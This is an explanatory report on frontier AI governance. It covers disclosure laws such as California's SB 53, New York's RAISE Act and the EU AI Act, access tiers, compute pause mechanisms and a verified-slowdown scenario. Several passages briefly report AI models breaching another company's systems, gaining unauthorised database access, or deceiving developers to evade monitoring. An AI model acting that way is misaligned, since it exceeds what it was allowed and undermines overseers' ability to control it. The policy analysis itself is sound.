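# Transparency Mandates and Access Controls in Frontier AI Governance

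## What can be disclosed, restricted or paused

Frontier AI governance is the law and policy of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Governments and companies have two main kinds of tools. A transparency mandate is a legal duty to tell the public or a regulator about models, risks, incidents or research. An access control limits who may use a model, hold a copy of it, run the hardware it needs or read the research behind it. Proposals that rely on disclosure often add a compute pause lever, a way to cut or freeze AI computing power broadly without assessing individual users or models.

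The same abilities make a model both useful and dangerous. A model that writes good software can also help a criminal write malware. Whether disclosure, restriction or a pause suits this problem depends on how developers build models and deliver them to users.

### How a model is made and delivered

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) names three technical inputs to AI. Data is the text, images and other material a model learns from. Algorithms are the code that sets the model's structure and training method. Compute is the computing power that runs those algorithms on the data, measured in operations or chips.

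A model starts as a network of simple processing units, and each connection between units has an adjustable strength called a weight. Training software feeds the network billions or trillions of examples, measures its errors and changes the weights to reduce those errors. The result is a very large file of numbers, the model weights. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough chips can run the model.

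According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, the main training stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In a shorter second stage, developers refine the model for particular tasks and train it to refuse harmful requests. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Inference, which means running the finished model to answer requests, also takes compute. Since early 2025, more of developers' gains have come from the second training stage and from letting models compute for longer at inference. A rule based only on the number of operations in the main training stage will therefore miss part of what makes a model capable.

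The developer then decides how much access to give to the model. Some models are available only to the company's staff. More often, the company keeps the weights on its servers, and customers type into an app or send requests from their own software through an application programming interface (API). Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model this way. The customer supplies extra training examples, and the company runs the training without releasing the weights.

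Developers can instead publish the weights for anyone to download. These open weights let researchers and small firms study and adapt models they could never afford to train, and keep sensitive data on their own machines. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that nobody can recall published weights, users can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot monitor how people use the model or make them install a fix.

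Capabilities can also spread without a developer deciding to publish a model. Someone who steals a model's weights gets everything that a download would provide. As of December 2025, there was no publicly confirmed case of such theft, although AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. Distillation is slower but requires no theft, because a developer trains a new model on a stronger model's answers. Some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples.

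### Where a rule can act

A rule can take hold at five points: research information, weights, hardware, training runs and use.

Research information covers papers, code, test results and training recipes. It also includes algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished methods that produce a more capable model with the same compute. A law can require a company to publish some of this information, and a company or government can also keep it confidential. Model weights are separate, since a company can publish its methods in full and still restrict access to the weights.

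Sastry and colleagues consider hardware the easiest of the five to control. Chips are physical objects, so inspectors can count them and sellers can refuse buyers, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are intangible and people can copy them at almost no cost. Large clusters also draw a conspicuous amount of electricity, and a handful of firms dominate key steps of chip production. The researchers warn, however, that better algorithms and better chips make compute-based rules less effective over time, and that small specialised models can be dangerous without using much compute.

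A rule on training runs can take effect before the model exists. California's SB 1047, the 2024 *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, was a bill that would have required developers to have a written safety protocol and a means of full shutdown in place before training began. Rules on use apply last, and they work well only while the model stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can vet customers, log and limit requests, and close accounts.

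These points depend on one another. Vetting customers achieves little once the weights are public or a competitor has used the published recipe to build an equivalent model. Mistakes are also easier to correct at some points than at others. A company can reopen a wrongly closed account the next morning, but it can't make a published training recipe secret again.

### Seeing, acting and stopping

Arguments about whether AI should be "open" tend to run together three questions: who may see, who may act, and who may stop everyone.

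A company can control who sees information about a model separately from who can use it. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, observes that a file of weights is both information, which people can inspect and copy, and a tool, which they can use. A company can therefore let people use the model without giving them the weights. It can also let an auditor read its test results and training methods without granting any right to use or release the model.

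*Position Paper* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) divides access more finely, by which part of the model somebody can reach (weights, code, training data), what they may do with it (query, inspect, fine-tune), and which group they belong to (staff, regulators, auditors, the public). The paper also points out that publishing weights, which seems like the most open option, leaves the authorities knowing less about who is using the model and for what, because people can then run private copies.

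A body can have the power to pause AI without the power to require disclosure or restrict access. *d/acc* (2025), by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, describes an example. Industrial AI hardware would contain a trusted chip that let it run only if it received signatures each week from three international bodies. The same signatures would authorise every device, so the bodies could not keep one running without keeping them all running. The aim was to be able to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 per cent for one to two years at a critical moment. The three bodies could halt the industry, but they would have no say over who any company's customers were and could not see its research.

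The shutdown clause in SB 1047 was narrow. It required developers to be able to switch off only the models they directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

### Broad and fine-grained rules

A broad rule applies in the same way to every party it covers, while a fine-grained rule varies by user, model, task or machine. A law that treats all developers above a certain amount of training compute alike is still broad, because a size threshold alone does not make a rule fine-grained. Either kind of rule can address any of the three questions.

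| Question | Broad rule | Fine-grained rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who may see? | Every large developer publishes its test results | Cleared auditors read the full research and the public gets an edited report |
| Who may act? | Anyone can buy access on the same terms | Vetted security teams get a stronger version than other customers |
| Who may stop activity? | International bodies halt most AI computing at once | A company closes one account, or a regulator one data centre |

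Broad rules take little judgement to apply, but they are poorly targeted. This was California governor Gavin Newsom's main objection when he vetoed SB 1047. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that the bill would hold large systems to strict standards for "even the most basic functions", whether or not anyone was using them in high-risk settings, while smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous. Buterin, who had defended the bill against the charge that it threatened open source, later made a related criticism. The bill's main threshold was a training cost of $100 million, but within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a model of leading quality for a reported $6 million.

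Fine-grained rules are better targeted only if the people applying them know enough to target them well. Someone must check who each user is, infer what the user intends, keep records and revise the categories as models change. Whoever does this gains discretion over other people's work. Kembery and colleagues found little hard evidence on how different kinds of access contribute to benefit or harm, and doubted that companies have the incentive to decide well when caution would reduce their revenue.

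### One model under two regimes

Suppose a company finishes training a model that is far better than its predecessors at finding security flaws in software. A hospital's technicians could use it to find and fix flaws in their systems, but an extortion gang could find the same flaws by typing much the same request.

Under a disclosure-and-pause regime, the law requires a company to publish its test results, its research and its safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the model is acceptably safe. The company keeps the weights on its servers and sells access to anyone on equal terms, so both hospitals and criminal gangs can subscribe. Software makers learn immediately what is now possible and can start looking for flaws in their own code. Academics can read the safety case and identify tests that the company left out. Competitors can also study the published methods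 and begin building their own versions.

When attacks start, officials can demand incident reports and order a pause. But the pause would also stop every other company's models, along with the translation and record-keeping services that the hospital runs on them. A government might accept that disruption to prevent a catastrophe, but it would be very unlikely to do so over a wave of extortion, and the gang can count on that. The advantages of this approach are that nobody has had to decide which customers are honest, and the public knows nearly as much about the model as its maker does.

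Under a permission regime, the company or a government agency sorts applicants into access tiers, which set what each class of vetted user may do. Banks and makers of operating systems get the full model, while ordinary customers get a version that declines to write working attacks. The research stays confidential. A hospital that applies waits several weeks for approval. A volunteer who maintains a small piece of code used in thousands of products gets the lowest tier because she has no employer to vouch for her, while a gang member who works at a bank gets the highest. When the company identifies him from the logs, it can close his account without interrupting anyone else's service.

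When a company offers tiered access to a model, outsiders cannot check its account of what the model can do or whether the model's refusals can be bypassed. The tiers also stop controlling who has these capabilities if someone steals the weights or a rival publishes an equally capable model, which may happen perhaps a year later. Until then, the tiers give defenders a head start, and its value depends on how many flaws they fix in that time.

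### From GPT-2 to the restricted releases of 2026

In February 2019 most AI researchers still routinely shared their trained models. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) described GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion weights. The company released a much smaller version but withheld the full weights, the dataset and the training code, for fear that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. OpenAI accepted that other groups could reproduce the work, but it wanted to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), Jeremy Howard of the teaching group fast.ai described the reaction among academic language researchers as largely negative; some of them suspected a bid for publicity.

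OpenAI released successively larger versions over several months, a method it called staged release, and gave selected partners early access to the largest for study. It published the full model in November 2019, having seen "no strong evidence of misuse". Survey readers rated the largest model's text only slightly more credible than that of the next size down, at 6.91 against 6.72 out of 10. The lack of strong evidence of misuse settled little, because the model was weak and only nine months had passed. OpenAI conceded that it could not know of every threat, and that determined groups could build such models without its help.

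Shevlane's 2022 chapter named the next approach structured access. It controls how users interact with a model, to prevent harmful use and to stop users from escaping the controls by modifying or rebuilding the model. Shevlane argued that GPT-2 did not qualify because OpenAI had only chosen which files to release, and the smaller versions were worse at everything, including harmless tasks. His main example was GPT-3, which OpenAI offered through an API with rules for each kind of use. OpenAI generally allowed keyword extraction, prohibited spam, and required individual review for social media posts.

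Shevlane considered the objection that structured access concentrates power in the companies that grant it. He replied that distributing a model lets each recipient use it but gives them no say over how others use it, and that governments could set the terms of access themselves. The second point depends on governments being willing to do so, and in 2022 the companies were setting the terms alone.

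SB 1047 would have put binding duties on developers, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 and attention moved to disclosure. Within weeks, two writers who had disagreed about the bill, one of them a former OpenAI researcher, published the proposals they agreed on in the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). They wanted companies to announce major new capabilities when they first observed them, publish the goals they train models to follow, open their safety cases to public comment, and protect whistleblowers. California's next bill, SB 53, also focused on disclosure. Amendments from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) would have made developers state whether they could shut a model down, whereas SB 1047 would have required them to have that ability. Restriction returned in April 2026, when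 Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations under the programme described in its *Project Glasswing* (2026).

Actual regimes mix these designs. SB 1047 paired a broad threshold and a shutdown duty with a fine-grained rule for operators of computing clusters. According to an earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, operators would have had to check their customers' identities and be able to cut off an individual training run. Anthropic published a detailed account of the capabilities and safety properties of the model that it was withholding from general use. Buterin's pause, though blunt, would spare consumer devices. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario written as a recommendation, combines nearly complete openness about research with strict secrecy about weights.

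## Laws that require companies to publish safety information

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked a group of academics how California should govern frontier models instead. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), is based on the motto "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning. AI companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check their claims. A government that regulates early may entrench rules that don't work, but one that waits may act too late. Requiring disclosure now gives it evidence for later rules.

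In July 2025, Anthropic proposed a similar plan in *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*, calling for a law that would apply only to the largest developers. They would have to publish a safety framework, publish a summary of their tests with each new model, and tell the truth about whether they were following the framework. Anthropic and its main competitors already published such documents voluntarily, so the law would add little to their work, but it would make it harder for a company to quietly stop publishing them under competitive pressure.

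California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have since adopted most of its wording.

### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but not inference. A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training a model that it intends to take past this threshold. It becomes a "large frontier developer", with many more duties, if it and its affiliates together had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

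The duties concern catastrophic risk, which the act limits to single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion in property. The model must also contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or by evading the control of its developer or user. The act doesn't cover biased hiring software or most fraud.

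Each large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The document describes how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

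Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. For smaller developers, the report is a short list of facts, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A company can include all of this in the system card, the technical document that developers commonly publish with a new model.

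**Reports to the state.** A frontier developer has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Four kinds of event qualify:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to model weights without authorisation, and death or injury results;
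- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Large developers also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries and the incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The public will instead get an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents, starting in 2027.

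**Whistleblowers.** A developer may not punish or silence a "covered employee" who reports a breach of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, to the state Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel and give the person who reported monthly updates. In court, an employee has to show only that the report probably contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report.

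Companies can redact parts of their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

**Penalties.** Only the Attorney General can sue, and the penalty is up to $1 million per violation. Violations include failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, making a materially false statement, and breaking the company's own framework. A false statement is excused if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a smaller developer that never published its release report would break the law without risking a fine under it.

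### From a published promise to safer conduct

For a publication requirement to make a model safer, the company must state what it will do, outsiders must compare that statement with its conduct, and the company must change its conduct because it could lose money or damage its reputation if the two don't match.

Suppose a company's framework promises that two outside teams will test the safeguards of any model that could help a novice make a pathogen, but the company's report at release mentions only one team. A journalist can spot the difference by comparing the two documents, and the Attorney General can sue the company for breaking its own framework. Falsely reporting two teams would be a second violation. If the framework had promised only to "consult external experts where appropriate", using one team would not have violated it.

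SB 53 does little to prevent vague disclosures. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection observed that the bill sets no particular standards for them and requires developers to explain only "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risk. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scored the wording of the act, rather than companies' behaviour under it, against ten governance principles, including safety and accountability, and found only partial or vague alignment. The wording gives companies an incentive to keep their promises vague, because they can be fined for breaking a precise promise but face little risk of a fine over a vague one. A company can also weaken a promise that has become inconvenient, as long as it publishes the change and a reason within 30 days.

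Defenders of the act see the lack of prescribed standards as an advantage. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that disclosure and incident reporting allow experimentation that technical requirements or approval before release would prevent. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three state laws for the American Enterprise Institute, likewise calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. This is a good argument against writing today's tests into a statute, but a weaker one against requiring companies to state their own thresholds in terms that an outsider could check.

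Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves enforcement dependent on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. Singer and colleagues, by contrast, describe the approach as empowering government bodies to verify what companies claim. The statute's text fits the objection better. The Office of Emergency Services receives summaries and reviews incident reports, but nothing in the act lets it test a model, inspect a company's records or send in an auditor.

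Even a proven violation may cost a company little. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of a year's sales for a firm just above the revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. Bad publicity, anxious customers and lawsuits under other laws may matter more, but their effect is hard to predict.

SB 53 also does not prevent a company from acting recklessly if it is honest about what it does. A developer could publish a framework with weak safeguards, follow it, report alarming test results in full and release the model the same day. The disclosures would give legislators and the public a reason to object, but the act gives no official the power to stop the release.

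### New York, Illinois and the European Union

Later laws fix some of these weaknesses. According to IAPP's *The new frontier*, Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (RAISE Act) in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amendment of March 2026 brought it into line with California's law. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same thresholds and definition of catastrophic risk as California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

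New York requires companies to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has happened, or of learning enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. So a company can't postpone the deadline by leaving its investigation unfinished. Framework documents must describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic. A company also needs the state's agreement to report internal-use risks less often than every three months.

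The larger difference is that New York's law creates a dedicated regulator. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) describes a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further reporting and publication rules, including rules on what a company must disclose after an incident. If the first frameworks prove useless, New York can demand better ones without passing another law. Large developers must also register with the office and, if privately held, name everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of the company.

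Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed the third law, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in early July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), it goes significantly further than its predecessors by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Starting in 2028, the auditor will judge whether the company has substantially complied with the law, a check that SB 53 lacks. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) adds that large developers must publish their transparency reports in machine-readable form, which should help researchers compare companies.

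The European Union relies less on public scrutiny and more on a regulator with its own powers. The EU AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The Act has no revenue threshold. Besides reporting serious incidents, providers of such models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and protect the models from theft.

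A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign it send a safety framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. They publish only summaries, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. The deadline for a first incident report depends on the harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harms. The theft of model weights counts as a cybersecurity breach even if nobody is hurt, whereas the three American laws require companies to report theft only if it leads to death or injury.

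The AI Act lets the Commission, acting through the AI Office, demand documents and information from a provider. If the answers are insufficient, or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through an API or to the source code. It can then require the provider to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. Under the Act, the Commission can enforce these duties from August 2026, a year after they began. For a company with $20 billion in annual sales, the maximum fine would be $600 million.

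| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | Registration January 2027; framework and audit January 2028 | August 2025 |
| Training compute | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁵ operations (presumption of systemic risk) |
| Revenue threshold for the heavier duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | None |
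| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Check on the company's account | None built in | Office with rule-making power | Annual independent audit | Regulator can demand information and evaluate the model |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

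Despite these differences, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes signs of a consensus on how to regulate frontier models, centred on companies adopting and publishing safety frameworks. Legislators in Michigan and Massachusetts have proposed similar bills.

### The first year of SB 53

In 2026 OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Incident reporting is meant to reveal events like this, but California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a GovAI policy brief by Zaheed Kara published that September. This is unsurprising, because under the act's definitions a break-in by a model counts only if it causes death, injury or catastrophic damage, or if the model deceived its own developer in a way that shows a materially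 higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI did notify the European authorities.

Kara finds that the public learned of this and similar incidents through independent research and through disclosures by AI companies, government testers and the companies that the agents had breached. California's system may also have received reports, since these are confidential and the first public summary is not due until 2027. But the finding does show that a frontier model can break into another company without triggering the reporting duty. Kara recommends that governments extend the duty to near misses, which aviation regulators have long collected reports of to find faults before they cause a crash.

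The usefulness of an incident report also depends on the investigation that follows. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that the state laws require developers to report incidents but don't specify how incidents should be investigated or what evidence developers must keep. An AI agent may take thousands of small steps over several hours, and if the company deletes the logs, nobody can later establish whether the model misunderstood its instructions or ignored them. SB 53 requires companies to keep unredacted versions of their published documents for five years, but it has no such rule for logs. The European regime has part of the same weakness. Kara notes that it doesn't require an independent external investigation or the routine sharing of lessons with other developers.

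Singer and colleagues published the most substantial study of SB 53 in November 2026. They observe that in the year after the law passed, models exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases, risks that had previously been hypothetical. They consider the law "a critical first step" but conclude that California must become better able to evaluate models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They add that the state must prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, which could make capabilities grow much faster than an annual review of the rules is designed to handle.

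Much also depends on how California carries out the law, such as which companies it decides to cover, how detailed it requires a framework to be, and how officials separate urgent incident reports from trivial ones. The study is mainly a guide to those decisions, and it does not claim that SB 53 has already made companies safer. Its contributors know the law firsthand, and some now have a stake in it. One has joined the Office of Emergency Services, and another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has joined Anthropic.

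### Who can speak up, and who bears the cost

When the state has no inspectors, it must rely mainly on employees to learn that a company has broken its safety promises. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed eligibility for whistleblower protection and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. The final text covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", which includes a member of the safety team but probably not an engineer who works on training speed and happens to see a falsified test result.

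That engineer still has some protection, because SB 53 leaves California's general whistleblower statute in place for other employees. That statute protects employees who report violations of the law, such as a false statement about test results. It offers much less to an employee who sees a serious danger that breaks no rule, and there will be many such dangers because SB 53 lets companies set their own rules. Restricting the new channels to risk staff may keep out trivial complaints. But large AI companies divide their work among many teams, and people outside the safety team may be the only ones who know that a safeguard isn't working.

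Critics on the other side worry about cost. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, by the startup lobbying group Engine, argues that laws aimed at the most resource-heavy models still affect the small firms that build products on them. A delayed release or a higher price would affect those firms even though the laws give them no duties. The direct burden is light, however. A startup that adapts another company's model does not appear to count as a frontier developer, because the definition depends on the computing power the developer itself has used or intends to use. A smaller company that does train a frontier model must publish a page of basic facts and report incidents.

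SB 53's company-size threshold is based only on revenue, which may exempt too many companies. A company that has raised billions from investors but has no product to sell could train one of the most capable models without having to publish a framework or a risk assessment. Anthropic's proposal suggested an alternative threshold of about $1 billion in annual spending on research and capital equipment, which would cover such a company.

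The compute threshold will also need revision. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that an overly broad definition burdens relatively benign models. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. In making its recommendations, the department must consider whether outsiders could verify that a company falls under the definition.

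### Models used only inside a company

SB 53 requires a company to publish the public report when it deploys a model, which means making it available for outsiders to use, alter, copy or build into other software. Giving outsiders access to a model mainly for development or testing does not count. On this wording, a release to a few selected customers triggers the report, but use by the company's own staff does not, however extensive. A developer could finish a model in January, use it internally all year to write code and run experiments, and publish nothing about it until a December launch.

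Some of the most serious risks the act covers can arise during those months. Someone can steal an unreleased model's weights, and a model with access to the company's systems can try to evade the company's monitoring. If the model is also helping to build its successor, the public learns about each generation only after the company has moved on to the next.

SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to explain how the company manages the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The company must also send the state confidential summaries of its assessments of these risks, and incidents inside the company are reportable if they meet the law's definition. But the duty to send summaries applies to "any assessment" that the company has made, so a company that makes few assessments has little to send, and the summaries are not public. The EU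 AI Act is also limited in how it covers internal use, because it applies to companies that place a model on the European market.

Legislators could require disclosure earlier. In 2024 Dean Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had disagreed about SB 1047, proposed that companies announce major new capabilities when they first observe them. This would remove much of the delay between discovery and disclosure. But competitors and spies would also learn which company had something worth stealing, months before the company had finished securing it. A prompt confidential report to the state would avoid that problem, but the public would have to trust officials who currently have no power to test the model.

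### Federal preemption

Congress can preempt these state laws, meaning override them with a federal law. SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. California can let companies satisfy the incident-reporting duty by following a federal rule that is at least as strict, and New York and Illinois have comparable provisions. As of early December 2026, Congress had passed no law that preempts the three state acts.

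The first federal attempt to block state AI laws, a proposed moratorium, failed in Congress in 2025. President Trump then issued Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* explains that the order cannot stop states from passing laws, but it threatens them with lawsuits and the loss of federal funds, and it targets disclosure requirements for AI companies, among other things. According to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, the order led Colorado, Utah, Texas and some other states to withdraw or narrow their AI legislation, but did not stop California, New York or Illinois.

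Those who want a single national law argue that companies can't sensibly follow fifty different ones. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a Cato Institute commentary on Senator Maria Cantwell's federal framework, Londono (2026) calls a patchwork of state rules costly, confusing and self-defeating, and contends that a federal framework will help only if it preempts those rules. The argument is stronger for AI law in general than for these three acts. Latham & Watkins advise developers that a compliance programme built for California and New York should need only modest adjustments for Illinois, apart from the audit. OpenAI, which had opposed earlier bills of this kind, endorsed the Illinois one and described the process as a kind of reverse federalism, in which a few large states set the national standard.

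In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a discussion draft of the *Great American AI Act* on 4 June 2026. The GW Regulatory Studies Center describes the draft as essentially making the three states' regime federal, with some additional provisions. How much such a law would change depends on whether it allowed states to set stricter requirements. Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in 2025 that SB 53 was too weak to serve as the national standard. A federal law that barred states from going beyond SB 53 could end Illinois's audit requirement before the first audit took place.

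The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is also pending in the House. The Hoover Institution's *The Regulatory State(s)* listed it in October among the sources for an interview with the economist Patrick McLaughlin, who compares state-by-state AI rules to the many tolls that medieval shippers paid along the Rhine. The bill will lapse if the current Congress does not pass it before ending on 3 January 2027.

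Londono (2026) writes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that members of the new Congress have shown an appetite for heavier AI regulation, but that any bill must survive the veto of a president whose administration prefers light regulation. In California, Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *RTFB*, legislators introduced two bills on 7 December 2026. AB 1 would strengthen SB 53, and SB 27 would limit the compute that companies can devote to AI research.

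## Making AI research public while keeping model weights secret

The laws in California, New York and Illinois make companies describe their safety practices but let them keep their research confidential. Under a proposal called total research transparency, almost all of that research would be public, while model weights would stay secret. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group headed by Daniel Kokotajlo, made the proposal in July 2026 in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year scenario in which governments handle AI as the group recommends.

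Making AI research public would be a big change from current practice. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan et al., 2025) scored developers out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data and compute were among the topics companies disclosed least about. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, which added new indicators and rated Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time.

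### A slowdown that both sides can check

In the scenario, AI dominates the 2028 American presidential election, and the winner makes a deal with China to slow AI development. Without the deal, companies would have built superintelligence (AI that is better than the best humans at everything, and faster and cheaper) in 2030. Instead, it arrives in 2040. In an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, Kokotajlo ranked the dangers the plan addresses: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, a third world war, lost jobs, and terrorists with biological weapons.

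Neither government trusts the other, so the agreement has to work even if both try to cheat. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who contributed some of the scenario's text, explains how. The two governments jointly control the supply of new AI chips and find existing ones, most of which sit in data centres too large to hide. The AI Futures Project expects the governments to find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The chips then go into licensed data centres that the other side may inspect. Both countries raise a ceiling on AI capabilities at the same pace until the mid-2030s, when they pause with models at about the level of top human experts and use them for safety research. If the deal collapses, each side can destroy the other's computing capacity.

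Kokotajlo and his co-authors set three requirements for any rule on who may see AI research under such a deal:

- The American and Chinese governments must be able to verify how the other side uses its compute, without relying on trust.
- Model weights must be safe from theft by the most capable states, because a stolen model would speed up covert projects and make misuse easier.
- Ordinary customers must keep access to frontier models, since people learn more from using a model than from reading test results about it.

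Filtered transparency, under which only auditors and cleared staff see the full research, could also meet these requirements. The group recommends total transparency because it fears bad regulation more than covert projects, even though it guesses that about two thirds of algorithmic progress would leak to such projects.

The authors put the chance that governments adopt Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 per cent, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of another interview with Kokotajlo. He also told Lawfare that he partly regretted making the scenario wait for China before anything important happens. He now thinks the United States is more likely to get a deal if it has already implemented a good version of the rules at home.

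### Two kinds of data centre, three databases

The plan separates the data centres that create models from those that run them. Research data centres host experiments and training runs. Technology companies still own and operate them, but several share each campus. American and Chinese auditors check that monitoring devices log what happens there. Inference data centres run only approved models. They accept requests from anyone but release only verified model outputs.

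The research data centres sort their information into three databases.

| Database | What it holds | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque internal | Weights, the numbers a model computes while running (activations), some training data and some training settings | No human, including the company's own staff |
| Transparent internal | All other information, including code, prompts and the models' written reasoning | People physically inside the secure area |
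| Transparent public | A record of everything that enters or leaves the research data centre, including researchers' activities and the public's queries | Everyone |

Anyone may request material from the transparent internal database. A historian of science could ask for a piece of training code, or have an AI inside the data centre search the records and write a short report on one line of research. All of this material leaves the data centre through a channel limited to about 1 megabyte per second, and people bid for space on it in a continuous auction. Code takes up little space, so almost all algorithms would become public immediately.

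Members of the public could also buy compute in the research data centres and use it remotely on the same terms as company researchers. They could run experiments on half-trained models or watch a model's error rate fall during training. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026), by a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, summarises the rule as letting everyone see whatever any AI researcher can see and run any experiment a researcher can run.

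Rules for running finished models depend on three levels of risk:

- **Extreme risk** covers AI that does AI research. It runs inside the research data centres under special security controls.
- **High risk** covers work such as building robots, making chips or studying dangerous pathogens. It runs in the inference data centres, which must keep a log of what the AI does.
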